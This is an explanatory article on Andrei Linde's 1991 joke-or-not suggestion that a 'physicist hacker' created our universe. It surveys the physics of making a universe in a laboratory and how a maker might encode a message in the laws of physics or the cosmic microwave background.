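# Andrei Linde's suggestion that our universe was made in a laboratory by a "physicist hacker"

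## What did Linde suggest, and how seriously did he mean it?

Andrei Linde is a Russian-American cosmologist at Stanford University and one of the founders of inflation, the theory that the early universe expanded exponentially for a very brief period. In October 1991 he posted *Hard Art of the Universe Creation*, a technical paper about how new universes might form. The paper is mostly calculation, but at the very end Linde asked whether our own universe "was created not by a divine design but by a physicist hacker".

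Linde's hacker is a scientist in another universe. He obeys that universe's physics and uses laboratory equipment to start a new universe, which then grows without his help.

### Inflation and new universes

Linde's suggestion would hardly be worth discussing without inflation. He points out that anyone making a universe as large and long-lived as ours would otherwise have to supply at least as many particles as we can observe in the whole sky. With inflation, the maker needs only a small seed. According to the Kavli Foundation's *2014 Kavli Prize in Astrophysics* (2014), the infant universe doubled in size more than 60 times in under 10⁻³³ seconds, growing by a factor of more than a billion billion. Such expansion would make space look much the same everywhere, as astronomers observe, while faint quantum fluctuations grew into galaxies. The foundation gave Linde, Alan Guth and Alexei Starobinsky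 its 2014 astrophysics prize for the theory of inflation.

A scalar field drives the expansion. It has one value at each point of space, just as the air in a room has one temperature at each point, and its potential energy depends on that value. Stanford Magazine's *Worlds Without End* (2007) compares this to a skateboard ramp. The field starts high on one side, space inflates while the field slides down, and near the bottom the field's energy turns into the particles that make up matter.

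In Guth's version of the theory, inflation needed a phase change in the cooling universe, similar to water staying liquid below its freezing point. Linde's 1983 version, chaotic inflation, dropped that requirement. Inflation can begin wherever the field is large and smooth enough, at any density up to the highest that physics can describe. Near that limit, the natural unit of mass is the Planck mass, about 10⁻⁵ grams, at which quantum effects of gravity become strong. A seed for chaotic inflation might weigh only a few Planck masses, no more than a speck of dust.

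In 1986 Linde added self-reproduction, also called eternal inflation. Quantum jumps move the field downhill in some places and uphill in others. The uphill regions expand faster and produce more such regions, so new inflating domains keep forming forever. *A Balloon Producing Balloons, Producing Balloons* (Linde, 2012) contrasts this picture with the single balloon that cosmologists used to imagine.

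These domains may have different physics from ours. When inflation stops in a domain, its fields settle into one of their possible lowest-energy arrangements, called a vacuum state. That arrangement determines the particle masses and forces that any inhabitants will observe.

Some regions may also inflate into their own space and separate from the universe in which they began. Such a region is called a baby universe. According to Linde, a nearby observer outside the region would see a tiny black hole that soon evaporates, while an observer inside would correctly believe that he lived in an inflating universe.

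### The paper and its last paragraph

Linde wrote the paper to estimate how often such a thing happens. In classical physics, a small bubble of the right kind of field never grows large enough to inflate. A new universe therefore has to form by tunnelling, in which a quantum system crosses an energy barrier that it could not cross classically. Physicists usually calculated tunnelling by the Euclidean method, which treats the transition as motion in imaginary time. The method is elegant and works without gravity, but when physicists applied it to whole universes, they disagreed even about whether the exponent should have a plus or a minus sign. Linde complained that the method sometimes gave "correct answers, but not to the questions which were asked originally".

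His alternative, the stochastic approach, is deliberately crude. A quantum field is never still. Fluctuations of many wavelengths run through it, and now and then enough of them overlap to push the field, φ, to a high value across a wide region. Linde works out how high and how wide the bump must be if it is to grow instead of collapsing. He then computes the average square of the fluctuations on that scale, written ⟨φ²⟩, and reads the odds off a bell curve:

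P ~ exp(−φ² / 2⟨φ²⟩)

He first tested the formula on a case where he already knew the answer. For a massless field in flat space that interacts with itself with strength λ, the Euclidean method gives a probability that goes as exp(−8π²/3λ). The stochastic estimate goes as exp(−2π²/C²λ), where C is a number near one that reflects the uncertainty in the size of the bubble. The two agree exactly if C² is 3/4. In a universe that is already inflating, the exponent in the stochastic estimate was off by a factor of two, which can change the probability enormously, but a more careful version of the calculation removed the discrepancy.

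These successes are a fair reason to trust the method for ordinary tunnelling, but a weaker one for baby universes, where there was no agreed answer to check it against. Linde acknowledged this, listing several problems to resolve "before one gets too excited" and offering his estimates as a first, partial understanding that could not replace a complete investigation.

Linde wanted the numbers mainly because of what baby universes might explain about our own. Several physicists, including Sidney Coleman of Harvard, had argued that baby universes could change the properties of empty space in our universe, and might explain why empty space has so little energy. Our universe might also have begun as a baby universe. Linde thought this at least as good as the standard story of an origin from nothing, and conceptually much clearer. He pointed out that a universe that had separated from another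 might have inflated so little that its space would not be flat, which astronomers could check. He did not find that model natural, but he thought it better to know that the possibility existed. The idea that our universe came out of another one is therefore a serious part of the paper, and the closing passage adds the suggestion that someone made it on purpose.

Linde begins by complaining that making a universe seems useless. The maker could not draw energy from it or enter it, and Linde could think of little use for it except as a trash compactor. The maker could not sign it either, because inflation would stretch any writing so much that the inhabitants would spend billions of years in the corner of a single letter. But Linde suggested that a maker who could choose the vacuum state could put a message into the laws of physics, and that those laws could not be too simple if they were to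 carry much information.

The laws of physics in our universe are not simple. The proton is roughly 2,000 times as heavy as the electron, and other mass ratios look just as arbitrary. Linde wonders whether a message is the reason for the "strange features of our beautiful and imperfect world", then asks whether a physicist hacker created our universe. If so, he says, the calculations show that the hacker had a very difficult job. He ends by hoping that the hacker "did not make too many mistakes".

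Two of the sentences in which Linde presents the idea are questions, and the next begins with "if". He gives no probability for the hacker, although the paper is full of probabilities. He had shown, at most, that known physics might allow for such a person, and he claims no more than that.

### A joke, or not quite

The science writer Zeeya Merali (2017) reports that the referees at *Nuclear Physics B*, which published the paper in 1992, objected to a "dirty joke" and worried that religious people would take offence at scientists who meant to take over God's work. Linde changed the title and the abstract but would not remove the line about the hacker.

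It is hard to establish exactly what he changed. Merali gives the draft's title as "Hard Art of the Universe Creation", and the October 1991 version still has that title, with a drier subtitle about tunnelling and baby universes and an abstract of two plain sentences. The 1991 text is consistent with either of two explanations. The jocular title may have disappeared only in the journal, or the subtitle and flat abstract may already have been the concession.

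Merali calls the episode an act of censorship, which seems strong, since the passage survived. But the referees' worry does seem misplaced. Don Page, a physicist and evangelical Christian at the University of Alberta, saw little threat to his faith. He told her that even the most advanced hackers could not create a universe from nothing, as he believes God did. Linde's hacker would need a laboratory and material to start from.

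The journalist John Horgan heard the idea from Linde in 1992, while profiling him for the magazine *Discover*. The profile, which Horgan later republished in Scientific American as *My 1992 Profile of Cosmic Trickster and Inflation Pioneer Andrei Linde*, portrays Linde as a performer who does match tricks on colleagues at a Nobel symposium and always seems compelled to go a bit too far. Linde explained that physicists might be on the way to decoding a message from what Horgan calls our "cosmic parents", and gave a tiny smile. When Horgan asked what the message might be, the smile faded and Linde answered that "we are still not quite grown up enough to know".

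Horgan also tells a story that is a reason not to dismiss Linde's wilder remarks too quickly. In 1987 Linde proposed that an unseen mirror universe cancels out the energy of empty space in ours. He called the idea "absolutely crazy", and most of the physicists he told agreed. A year later Coleman reached the same conclusion by a different route, in a paper that cited Linde and that physicists were still debating in 1992. But the mirror universe was an answer to a recognised problem in physics, and other theorists could calculate with it, whereas the hacker suggestion contained nothing comparable for them to work on.

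Linde sounded bolder in 2004, when the writer Jim Holt interviewed him for *Slate*. He granted that one might take the idea as a joke, but thought it perhaps not entirely absurd, and said that the evidence favoured a hacker over a divine being. Holt warned readers that Linde was speaking with irony, but added that Linde did insist that making a universe in a laboratory was feasible in principle.

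Holt (2012) titled a short interlude in *Why Does the World Exist* "Could Our World Have Been Created by a Hacker?" According to Horgan's review of the book in Scientific American, *Is Cosmos a "Piece of Light Verse"*, Linde confided this suspicion to Holt "only half kiddingly", and the hacker would explain why reality is "far from perfect". Here the oddness of physics is a sign of imperfect work, whereas the main argument of the 1991 paper was that it might be the text of a message. The two readings are hard to reconcile, because a feature put there for us to read is not a mistake, although the paper's last line about mistakes already leaned towards the idea of imperfect work.

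According to Stanford Magazine, Linde called creating a universe in a laboratory "extremely speculative", but was known to ask, "not entirely in jest", how we can be sure that ours is not the result of some other physicist's tinkering. He also had a serious reason for considering the idea. He said that people tend to be passive about cosmology because the universe is so large, but that if we could make a new one, however improbable that seems, we ought to learn more about it and consider what would follow.

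The line that people now quote most comes from the next decade. In March 2014 a telescope team at the South Pole reported gravitational waves from the first instants of the universe, and a delighted Linde called the result a smoking gun for inflation. When Lisa Krieger (2014) interviewed him that month for the *Mercury News*, he laughed and said, "Maybe God is a physicist hacker," then added more quietly, "I am not so sure this is just a joke." He said almost the same sentence to Merali. The repetition suggests that he had settled on the view, or at least on how to phrase it. In more than twenty years he had neither withdrawn the idea nor built an argument for it. He also knew it could hurt his reputation. As Merali left his office after a day of talk about God and baby universes, he pointed at her notes and said that she probably had enough material to destroy it.

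The 2014 result was soon in doubt. *Smoking Gun No Longer Smoking* describes both Linde's first reaction and a later interview in which he disliked calling gravitational waves a smoking gun at all, since many versions of inflation predict waves too weak to detect. Even a sound result would have supported inflation without showing whether anybody started it.

Some readers of Holt's interview thought that Linde had become a crank, an eminent physicist passing off science fiction as research. Critics made a more careful version of this complaint in 2017 about Merali's book on universe-making, *A Big Bang in a Little Room*. They argued that a scientific claim needs evidence, and that there is none for a universe maker, whereas observation can test models of inflation to some degree.

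Linde's defenders reply that he was being ironic and that Holt had said so in print. That clears him of preaching a new creed, but in saying it they also concede most of what the careful critic wanted, because an ironic remark is not a scientific result. Linde's serious claim was narrower, and physicists can at least do calculations about it. He claimed that somebody with enough skill and energy could, in principle, start a universe.

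## Could anyone create a universe in a laboratory?

In *Can A Man-Made Universe Be Achieved by Quantum Tunneling Without an Initial Singularity?*, Guth compares the material needed to make a universe with and without inflation. In the older big bang theory, assembling the visible universe as it was one second after its beginning would take about 10⁸⁹ photons, a similar number of electrons and positrons, and 10⁷⁹ protons. These ingredients would weigh about 10⁶⁵ grams, ten billion times as much as everything visible today, because the expansion uses up most of the energy. With inflation, the only ingredient is a patch of false vacuum about 10⁻²⁴ centimetres across, whose mass Guth puts at about 10 kilograms. A false vacuum is a temporarily stable state with more energy than the true vacuum.

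### Why so little matter is enough

The density of a false vacuum stays the same as it expands. Guth illustrates this with a piston that closes a chamber full of false vacuum. Pulling the piston out creates more false vacuum at the same density, so the chamber holds more energy, which the pull must have supplied. The false vacuum therefore resists stretching, which means its pressure is negative. In general relativity, pressure produces gravity just as mass does, and a negative pressure this large makes gravity repulsive. The region expands exponentially, at a rate physicists write as H. In chaotic inflation, a slowly changing scalar field with a high potential energy has the same effect.

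Expansion at the rate H creates a horizon at a distance of about 1/H, in units where the speed of light is one. Space beyond the horizon recedes faster than light, so nothing that happens there can affect the centre. A region wider than this will inflate by itself, whatever surrounds it. Linde estimates the energy of the smallest such region from its volume and the energy density of the field, V. The horizon distance is proportional to M_p/√V, where M_p is the Planck mass. Cubing it and multiplying by V gives

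E ~ M_p³/√V

The seed is therefore lighter when the field is denser, because the volume shrinks faster than the density rises. At the highest density that physics can describe, V is about M_p⁴ and the seed weighs about one Planck mass. The other standard case is the energy scale of grand unified theories, which merge the electromagnetic and nuclear forces. There V^(1/4) is about 10¹⁴ GeV (billion electronvolts), and the formula gives roughly 320 kilograms, or 56 kilograms with the numerical factors for a sphere of radius 1/H. Linde rounds the figure to a hundred kilograms and Guth to ten.

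The mass required is modest, but the density is about 10⁷³ grams per cubic centimetre at the grand unified scale (Aguirre, 2007, *Eternal Inflation, past and future*). Guth "whimsically" assumes that some distant civilisation will be able to handle such densities, so that he can ask whether the laws of physics would allow the rest of the process.

Conservation of energy does not forbid making a universe from a small seed, even though the visible universe weighs about 10⁵¹ times as much as Guth's seed, because gravitational energy is negative. As the new universe inflates, the energy of its matter and the negative energy of its gravity grow together, and in a closed universe they cancel exactly. Linde adds that for an outside observer the total energy of the region does not grow. He also considers a universe that forms in empty space, without a seed. There, a surrounding zone of negative energy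 balances the positive energy of the new region, then spreads out and thins. A maker with a hot laboratory would not need this zone, because the hot matter supplies the energy.

The laboratory would also survive. The pressure inside the bubble is lower than the pressure outside, so an outside observer would expect the bubble to shrink, while an observer inside would see it inflate. Both are possible because the bubble grows by producing new space, not by expanding into existing space. A narrow throat, called a wormhole, connects the new space to the old at first and then pinches off. Linde calculates that a black hole with the mass of the inflating region would be wider than the region itself, which is why the maker would see only a tiny black hole. McCabe (2018) points out in *How to create a universe* that even without a black hole, the higher pressure outside would stop the bubble from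 engulfing the laboratory.

### The singularity at the start

Guth and two colleagues had worked out how a spherical bubble of false vacuum moves if its wall is very thin. Its radius obeys the same equation as the position of a ball rolling up a hill. A light bubble grows from zero size to a maximum radius and then collapses, like a ball that rolls partway up and back down. A bubble above a critical mass, about 10 kilograms at the grand unified scale, grows forever, like a ball that gets over the top. But tracing the heavy bubble back in time leads to a singularity, where density and curvature become infinite and the equations stop working.

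In *An Obstacle to Creating a Universe in the Laboratory* (1987), Edward Farhi and Guth proved that in classical physics an inflating bubble must begin in a singularity however it is made, at least if it is spherical. They used a theorem by Roger Penrose, which implies that matter that collapses far enough must end in a singularity. Applied backwards in time, the theorem implies that a region that expands fast enough, as an inflating bubble does, must have begun in one. Farhi and Guth concluded that this requirement "appears to be an insurmountable obstacle", and Guth later remarked that there do not seem to be any initial singularities available today.

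The proof has gaps. Farhi and Guth could not rule out a non-spherical bubble, although Guth suspects this reflects the limits of their mathematics. The theorem also assumes that a ray of light never meets negative energy. Quantum theory allows states that violate this assumption, but Guth did not know whether they could fill a large enough region.

Aguirre describes another result that leads to a similar conclusion without assuming a spherical bubble. Under the same energy rule, if there is no singularity and the way space is connected doesn't change, an inflating region larger than its own horizon must start from a region larger than the horizon of the universe around it. In our universe that means several billion parsecs, or more than ten billion light-years, so the maker would need a laboratory about the size of the visible universe.

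### Tunnelling past the obstacle

Penrose's theorem relies on classical equations, so in 1990 Farhi, Guth and Jemal Guven looked for a quantum way round it. They started with a bubble that needs no singularity because its mass is below the critical value. Under classical physics, this bubble would grow a little and then collapse. A larger bubble with the same mass would expand forever, and only an energy barrier separates the two. The small bubble might tunnel through the barrier and become the large one.

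To calculate a tunnelling rate by the Euclidean method, physicists look for a smooth geometry in imaginary time that connects the states before and after tunnelling. Farhi, Guth and Guven found that none existed, so they had to use what they called a "pseudomanifold", in which the measure of volume can change sign. Guth admits that this might mean tunnelling is impossible, but he doubts it, because no conservation law seems to forbid the process. In the same year, Willy Fischler, Daniel Morgan and Joseph Polchinski got the same answer by a different method that didn't have this problem. Their agreement is good evidence that the first team had calculated correctly, but both teams used the same simplified bubble.

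Even if the calculation is right, the maker has little hope of success at the grand unified scale. The exponent is about 10¹⁹, so the odds against success have some ten billion billion digits. Guth wrote that such a probability "must be considered equivalent to zero" for a laboratory. But he thought tunnelling might be possible near the Planck scale.

Linde had two complaints about this work. One was the thin wall. It suits Guth's original version of inflation, which does not produce a good universe, and Linde knew of no case where it would work in the standard versions of new or chaotic inflation. (New inflation is the 1982 version, in which the field starts on a flat plateau.)

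He also objected that nobody had explained where the small starting bubble would come from. The only known way to make one was to heat a region until its field changed state. But in every realistic model, the heat needed holds far more energy than the false vacuum does. The result is a ball of hot gas, which behaves differently from the empty bubble in the calculations.

Later work strengthened this second complaint. In *The universe out of a monopole in the laboratory?* (2006), Sakai, Nakao and colleagues credit Eduardo Guendelman and J. Portnoy with noticing that the small bubble has no stable size. It collapses as soon as it forms, so there is almost no time for tunnelling.

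### Linde's odds

Linde avoided both problems by applying his bell-curve formula, P ~ exp(−φ²/2⟨φ²⟩), directly to an inflating region. In chaotic inflation the field φ must reach at least about M_p. The bump must also be at least φ/√V wide, or the energy in its slopes will exceed V and prevent inflation. The average square of the fluctuations on that scale is roughly V/φ², apart from numerical factors, so

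P ~ exp(−Cπ²φ⁴/V)

where C is again an undetermined number near one. For the potential V = λφ⁴/4, in which λ measures how strongly the field interacts with itself, φ cancels and the exponent becomes −4Cπ²/λ. The weakness of gravity does not appear in this result, so with a large λ new universes could be fairly common.

Heat improves the odds because hot fields fluctuate more. It also ensures that the universe starts in the laboratory, whereas in empty space nobody could choose the place. But the maker cannot keep raising the temperature T. Hot matter has an energy density of about T⁴, and once that exceeds V the region will not inflate. At the best temperature, about λ^(1/4) M_p, the probability reaches a ceiling of

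P ~ exp(−Cπ²/λ^(3/4))

With C set to one, the formulas give these values:

| Strength of the field's self-interaction | Empty space | Laboratory at the best temperature |
|---|---|---|
| λ = 1 | about 7 × 10⁻¹⁸ | about 5 in 100,000 |
| λ = 10⁻¹² | about 10 to the power of −17 trillion | about 10 to the power of −4 billion |

The figure of 5 in 100,000 is very uncertain. It would drop to about 3 in a billion if C were 2, and rise to nearly 1 in 100 if C were a half. Linde's formula also leaves out any factor multiplying the exponential, so the figure is not a success rate per attempt. The probabilities in the bottom row, by contrast, are too small to be worth considering for any value of C near one.

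The bottom row matters because it seems to describe our universe. Guth explains that the fluctuations that grew into galaxies would have been far too strong unless λ was about 10⁻¹². A maker who had to use the same field would have no chance of creating a universe. Linde suggests in a footnote that if there are several scalar fields, the weakest interaction sets the size of the fluctuations, while the strongest sets the odds of creating a universe. The maker could therefore use a strongly interacting field, if nature contains one, to start a universe that still has galaxies like ours.

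A lower energy scale does not help either. In new inflation the horizon is wider, so the fluctuations have to fill a larger region. The exponent gains a factor of (M_p/φ₀)³, where φ₀ is the value of the field in the true vacuum. If φ₀ is a ten-thousandth of M_p, that factor is a trillion. Success is therefore less likely in new inflation, which also needs a heavier seed.

Linde admits two weaknesses in the estimate. The new region might begin by contracting, and its field could then become uneven and collapse before inflation took hold. He thinks this unlikely for a region much wider than its horizon, because the repulsion inside is always strong and the walls cannot move inwards faster than light. Expansion should therefore take over within a fraction of the time 1/H.

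The other weakness is back-reaction, the effect of the growing bubble on the fluctuations that build it. These waves need time to overlap, usually longer than 1/H. If the bubble starts to inflate before they have all arrived, the expansion may push the late ones away. The fluctuations might then produce only a small bubble, which would still have to tunnel, and Linde's figures would be only an upper limit. Linde replies that the delay is short when φ is close to M_p, and that inflation itself makes long waves by stretching short ones. These arguments make the estimate plausible in the most favourable case but do not prove it.

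Linde concluded that creating a universe would require "a very good laboratory indeed". The chance of success is non-negligible only if inflation is chaotic, there are strong interactions or particles nearly as heavy as the Planck mass (M_p), and the experimenter can approach the Planck temperature, about 10³² degrees.

### Starting from a monopole

Sakai and colleagues proposed starting a universe from a magnetic monopole, a hypothetical particle with a single magnetic pole, like a north pole without a south. Grand unified theories predict monopoles, but nobody has detected one. In the proposal, the monopole's core is a small ball of false vacuum. The magnetic charge can keep the ball stable, so it does not collapse at once like the bubbles of 1990.

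Sakai and colleagues then imagine that a domain wall, a thin shell of field energy, surrounds the monopole, shrinks and hits it, adding to its mass. In their example the monopole is stable at a mass of 0.58, in units that make its charge 0.6. At a mass of 0.64 it lies inside a black hole and inflates. The whole process is classical, so it requires no quantum tunnelling.

Penrose's theorem still applies, so there must be a singularity somewhere. But a charged black hole has a more complicated interior than an uncharged one, and in this model the singularity lies in the new universe's past and the experimenter's future. The experimenter would therefore not need an existing singularity to begin.

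It is less clear that the new universe could form behind it. The route passes through the inner horizon of the black hole, a second boundary inside the outer one. Small disturbances there may grow without limit and create another singularity that blocks the way. *Charged False Vacuum Bubbles and the AdS/CFT Correspondence*, a 1999 paper, had already considered whether the "tunnel" to the inflating region might collapse. Sakai and colleagues cite mathematical work suggesting that spacetime may continue past such a singularity, but concede that the physical meaning of their solution is unclear.

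They also calculate a quantum version, in which a stable monopole inside a black hole becomes an inflating monopole by tunnelling. They call this "likely to happen in the laboratory", but only if the monopole's energy density is close to the Planck density. Linde had reached almost the same condition in a different way.

Ansoldi and Guendelman (2006), in *Child Universes in the Laboratory*, describe a related idea in which two monopoles merge into one heavy enough to inflate. They ask for a study of the full range of masses and charges, because the stability that Sakai and colleagues found might be due to the particular values that team chose.

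The practical questions were still open twelve years later. Ansoldi, Merali and Guendelman (2018), in *From Black Holes to Baby Universes*, list four:

- Can anyone find or make a seed? One experiment at the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva is looking for monopoles with layers of plastic that a passing monopole would damage.
- Could an accelerator supply the energy? Planned machines might, but only if gravity is much stronger at tiny distances than we think, as some versions of string theory allow.
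- Could the maker tell a baby universe from an ordinary microscopic black hole? Both would evaporate in a burst of particles, perhaps at different rates.
- Do baby universes already form by themselves in empty space, and what would that mean for quantum gravity?

Without a measurable difference in the burst, a physicist who created a universe would have no way of knowing they had done so.

### Does quantum gravity allow it?

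All these calculations combine gravity with quantum mechanics without a complete theory of how they fit together. A more fundamental objection comes from anti-de Sitter space (AdS), a model universe for which physicists have something closer to such a theory. Its empty space has negative energy, and it has a boundary. Everything that happens inside, including gravity, corresponds to events on that boundary, which are described by a conformal field theory (CFT), a quantum theory without gravity. Physicists call this correspondence holographic because a surface encodes a whole volume.

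In *Inflation in AdS/CFT*, Freivogel, Hubeny and colleagues (2005) worked out how an inflating bubble would appear on the boundary. They argue that it must be a mixed state, the incomplete description that remains when one ignores part of a quantum system. An experimenter, however, begins with materials in a pure state, which is a complete description, and quantum mechanics never turns a pure state into a mixed one. By this argument, no experiment could create an inflating region, even by tunnelling. Tom Banks had earlier objected that the inflating region would have more entropy than the black hole around it, which is hard to reconcile with holography.

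This is a strong argument, but our universe is not AdS. Freivogel and colleagues also rejected the tunnelling calculation without finding the error in it, and they wrote that physicists still needed to understand it. In *Some comments on embedding inflation in the AdS/CFT correspondence*, Lowe (2007) disputes the premise for one class of bubbles. He interprets them as states of a single CFT and finds that they respect the holographic limits on entropy.

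In 2025 and 2026 the debate shifted to whether holography allows baby universes at all. A baby universe that has pinched off is closed, meaning it has no boundary. *A no-go theorem for large N closed universes* (2025) reports growing evidence that a closed universe has only one possible quantum state. Taken literally, this would mean that nothing in such a universe could be different from how it is. The paper links this single state to the claim that baby universes cannot emerge from a conformal field theory, at least in the standard way.

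Other theorists think the single state reflects the observer's position. According to *The Baby Universe is Fine and the CFT Knows It* (2025), all closed universes look identical from outside, whatever happens inside them. *Observers, α-parameters, and the Hartle-Hawking state* (2026) traces the result to one approach to holography and contrasts it with another in which closed universes have many states.

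*Towards a holographic description of closed universes* (2025) goes further and argues that one of the main arguments for the single state is flawed. That argument uses a standard formula to assign the entire closed universe to any outside system that shares quantum correlations with it, however small. The paper gives an explicit example in which the formula fails.

Some proposals describe how a baby universe could still appear in the boundary theory. *"Filtering" CFTs at large N* (2025) looks for it in quantities that vary erratically as N, a measure of the boundary theory's size, increases. *Emergent Closed Universes in Symmetric Orbifold CFTs* (2026) describes a pure state that looks mixed if only simple measurements are made. Since the complete state is pure, something must supply the missing information, and the paper identifies it as a closed baby universe.

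If an inflating region could be hidden in the same way, its state would only appear mixed, and the 2005 argument against creating one would no longer hold. That remains a conjecture. The closed universes in these papers belong to idealised AdS models and do not grow from a bubble that an experimenter made.

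## Could the maker leave a message, and has anyone found one?

Before considering a message, Linde ruled out other uses for a new universe. Drawing energy from it would violate the conservation of energy. Nobody could enter it, because it is microscopic and extremely dense at first and later separates from ours. A message in ordinary writing would be unreadable, since inflation soon makes local conditions independent of how the universe began.

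Linde found one exception, the vacuum state, which inflation does not have to change. All inhabitants who do physics will measure the same masses and forces wherever they live, so a message written in the vacuum state could reach them all.

This method works only under certain conditions. The underlying theory must allow an enormous number of vacuum states, or the maker would have little to choose from. The chosen state must not be too simple, because a universe in which all particles had the same mass would carry a very short message. And inflation must start at a low enough energy that the whole universe keeps the vacuum state it started with.

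Linde's example of a suitably strange vacuum state has four mass ratios that resemble those in our universe. One is the ratio of the proton's mass to the electron's. In the other three, the W boson, which carries the weak nuclear force, is about 100 times as heavy as the proton; the X particle, a hypothetical particle of grand unified theories, is about 10¹³ times as heavy as the W boson; and the Planck mass is about 10⁴ times the mass of the X particle.

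### How long could the message be?

Choosing one of N vacuum states conveys log₂N bits, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Linde looked to string theory, in which particles are tiny vibrating strings and space has extra dimensions curled up too small to see. Each way of curling them up can give a different vacuum state. Physicists had long considered this abundance one of the theory's main problems, but Linde needed many states to encode a message. People usually quote a figure of 10⁵⁰⁰, as Scientific American does. That gives about 1,661 bits, enough for some 350 letters.

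The inhabitants would have to read the message by measuring constants. Each known digit of a constant gives about 3.3 bits, so reading all 1,661 bits would take about 50 constants known to ten digits each. The standard model of particle physics has only about 25 constants, and physicists know several of them to just two or three digits. Linde's four ratios, rounded as he gives them, hold about 13 bits in their leading digits and a little more in their powers of ten.

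### Does an easy universe keep its message?

Linde's last condition conflicts with his own estimate that a maker would be more likely to succeed with strong interactions and densities near the Planck scale. Under those conditions the new universe would also reproduce itself. Some of its domains would then approach the Planck density, where quantum jumps can be as large as M_p, according to *Inflation and String Cosmology*. These jumps carry the fields from one vacuum state to another, so the universe would end up with domains of every possible kind, and the laws its inhabitants measured would depend on which domain they happened to live in.

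Linde remarks that laboratory universes often start at a low enough density to avoid this, but he gives no figures. The threshold appears in a later paper by Linde, Linde and Mezhlumian, *From the Big Bang Theory to the Theory of a Stationary Universe*. During a time 1/H, the field rolls downhill by a certain amount and also makes a random quantum jump of about H/2π. Self-reproduction begins where the jump is larger than the roll. For the potential V = λφ⁴/4, that happens at

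φ* ≈ 0.9 λ^(−1/6) M_p

If λ is 1, the threshold is about 0.9 M_p. The field must reach about M_p to inflate at all, so a seed that can inflate will also reproduce itself. Linde's formula gives the maker odds of about 5 in 100,000 in this case, but the message is lost.

A weaker interaction raises the threshold only slowly. For the universe to double in size 60 times, the field has to start at about 3.7 M_p. The threshold is higher than that only if λ is below about 2 × 10⁻⁴, and Linde's formula then gives odds of creation of about 10⁻²⁵⁰⁰. With a single field of this kind, the maker cannot have both a realistic chance of success and a message that survives. Linde and colleagues point out that even below the threshold the message is not completely safe, because one rare, large jump can start self-reproduction.

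Linde's footnote about several scalar fields suggests a possible solution, although he does not apply it to the message. A strongly interacting field could start the universe, and a weakly interacting one could then drive most of the inflation. If the second field has λ = 10⁻¹², its threshold is about 88 M_p, so the field could start anywhere between 4 and 88 M_p without much risk.

The first field must still stay below its own threshold. For a seed at M_p, that requires λ below about 0.5, which lowers the odds of creation to about 4 in 100 million at best. Something must also raise the second field to several M_p throughout the seed. A long period of inflation near the Planck density could raise it through random jumps, but would probably scatter the vacuum states too. A second field therefore helps only if the maker has some other way to set it.

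### Could the maker choose the vacuum state?

Linde says little about how to choose a vacuum state, except that the proper combination of temperature, pressure and external fields would "hopefully" produce the desired one. In a note to *Eternal inflation, black holes, and the future of civilizations* (2000), Garriga, Mukhanov and colleagues reply that a new region may have to share its parent's constants, and that even if the constants can differ, we may be unable to control them. *Life, Intelligence and Multiverse* (2016) also treats it as unknown whether someone able to construct a universe could give it new physical laws.

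Precision is another difficulty. To select a single vacuum state out of 10⁵⁰⁰ using only temperature, pressure and one external field, the maker would have to set each of them to about 167 digits. Adding more external fields would reduce the precision needed for each setting. A maker who could reach only a thousand vacuum states could still send about ten bits.

Heat may make the choice harder. In many theories, a high enough temperature drives the fields to the same symmetrical state whatever their earlier values, and Linde's laboratory has to be extremely hot. The maker might then have to steer the fields while the seed cooled, in far less than a billionth of a second.

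### Sending a container

Garriga and colleagues considered sending a physical object instead of using Linde's method. They asked whether a civilisation that will eventually run out of energy could pass on its knowledge to a later one. Inflation stretches writing that is spread across space, but a sturdy container smaller than the horizon distance, 1/H, might hold together. Linde's elimination argument does not cover this possibility.

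The simplest plan is to put the container into space and wait for a new inflating bubble to engulf it. Such bubbles occasionally form by tunnelling in a universe whose expansion is accelerating, as ours is. But black holes also form at random, about exp(10¹²²) times as often, so a black hole would almost certainly swallow the container first.

A civilisation could instead make a small, high-energy region collapse with the container at its centre, and hope that a new universe forms inside the resulting black hole. The probability of this is roughly exp(−1/H²), with H in Planck units. At the grand unified scale, H is about 10⁻⁷ and the probability is about exp(−10¹⁴). Near the Planck scale the probability is much higher, but the horizon is smaller, so the container must be smaller too.

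A smaller container can hold less. Its information cannot exceed the entropy of the largest black hole that fits inside the horizon, which Garriga and colleagues give as

I_max = 1/(12H²)

The black-hole radius they use gives about 13 times as much, but this does not affect their conclusion. At the grand unified scale the limit is about 10¹³, or a thousand human genomes, and at the Planck scale almost nothing fits. Sending even one ordinary book, which they put at 10⁷, requires H² below about 10⁻⁸, and the chance of success is then at most exp(−10⁸). As with Linde's method, the maker has to give up either the message or any real chance of creating the universe.

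Delivery is also a problem because the new region would contain infinitely many civilisations but only a finite number of containers, so any particular civilisation would have zero probability of finding one. Garriga and colleagues therefore suggest a container that looks for a star and uses its energy to broadcast, or one that rebuilds the original civilisation.

Two members of the team, Garriga and Vilenkin, later decided that the effort was pointless. In *Many worlds in one* (2001), they argue that an infinite region contains infinitely many patches the size of our observable universe, but only a finite number of histories can happen in each, so every history that physics permits happens infinitely often. Copies of the message will therefore turn up by chance anyway, along with many more nonsense messages, and sending a finite number of containers adds nothing. A message in the laws of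 physics would at least reach everyone who lives under those laws.

### The sky as a billboard

Hsu and Zee knew of Linde's suggestion, but in *Message in the Sky* (2005) they preferred the cosmic microwave background (CMB) as the place for a message. They took no position on whether the universe had a maker and asked only where a maker would put a message. Any technologically advanced civilisation can observe the CMB, whereas a message in a genome would reach only creatures with the right biochemistry.

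They give two reasons against using constants. The first is that the strength of a force changes with the energy of the measurement. This objection is weak, since readers could agree on a standard energy, and the ratio of the proton's mass to the electron's does not have this problem. The second reason is stronger. Nobody could measure a constant precisely enough to read a long message, since a message of 100,000 bits would take about 30,000 digits.

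The CMB has slightly warmer and cooler patches, which cosmologists sort by angular size. The number l labels patches about 180°/l across, and C_l measures how strongly the temperature varies at that size. Observers in distant galaxies see different patches, but the same laws set the underlying values of C_l.

In Hsu and Zee's scheme, the maker adds small irregularities to the potential of the field that drives inflation. These make the fluctuations at each scale stronger than average, weaker than average or average, which gives three symbols. The maker uses them to write Cartan matrices, square grids of the numbers 2, −1 and 0 that identify the symmetries behind the forces of nature. The message starts with the simplest matrices, so that readers can learn the code, and ends with the matrix for the symmetry that unites the forces. One candidate for that symmetry, called E(6), has a matrix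 with 36 entries, which would take about 57 bits.

This is close to Linde's method, because the shape of the potential is itself a law of physics. The maker would still be writing the message in the laws, and it would be visible in the CMB.

The length of the message depends on how precisely anyone can measure C_l. A single sky provides only 2l + 1 samples at each scale, which leaves about √l distinguishable values. Hsu and Zee count every combination up to l = 10,000 and get a limit of 10⁵ bits.

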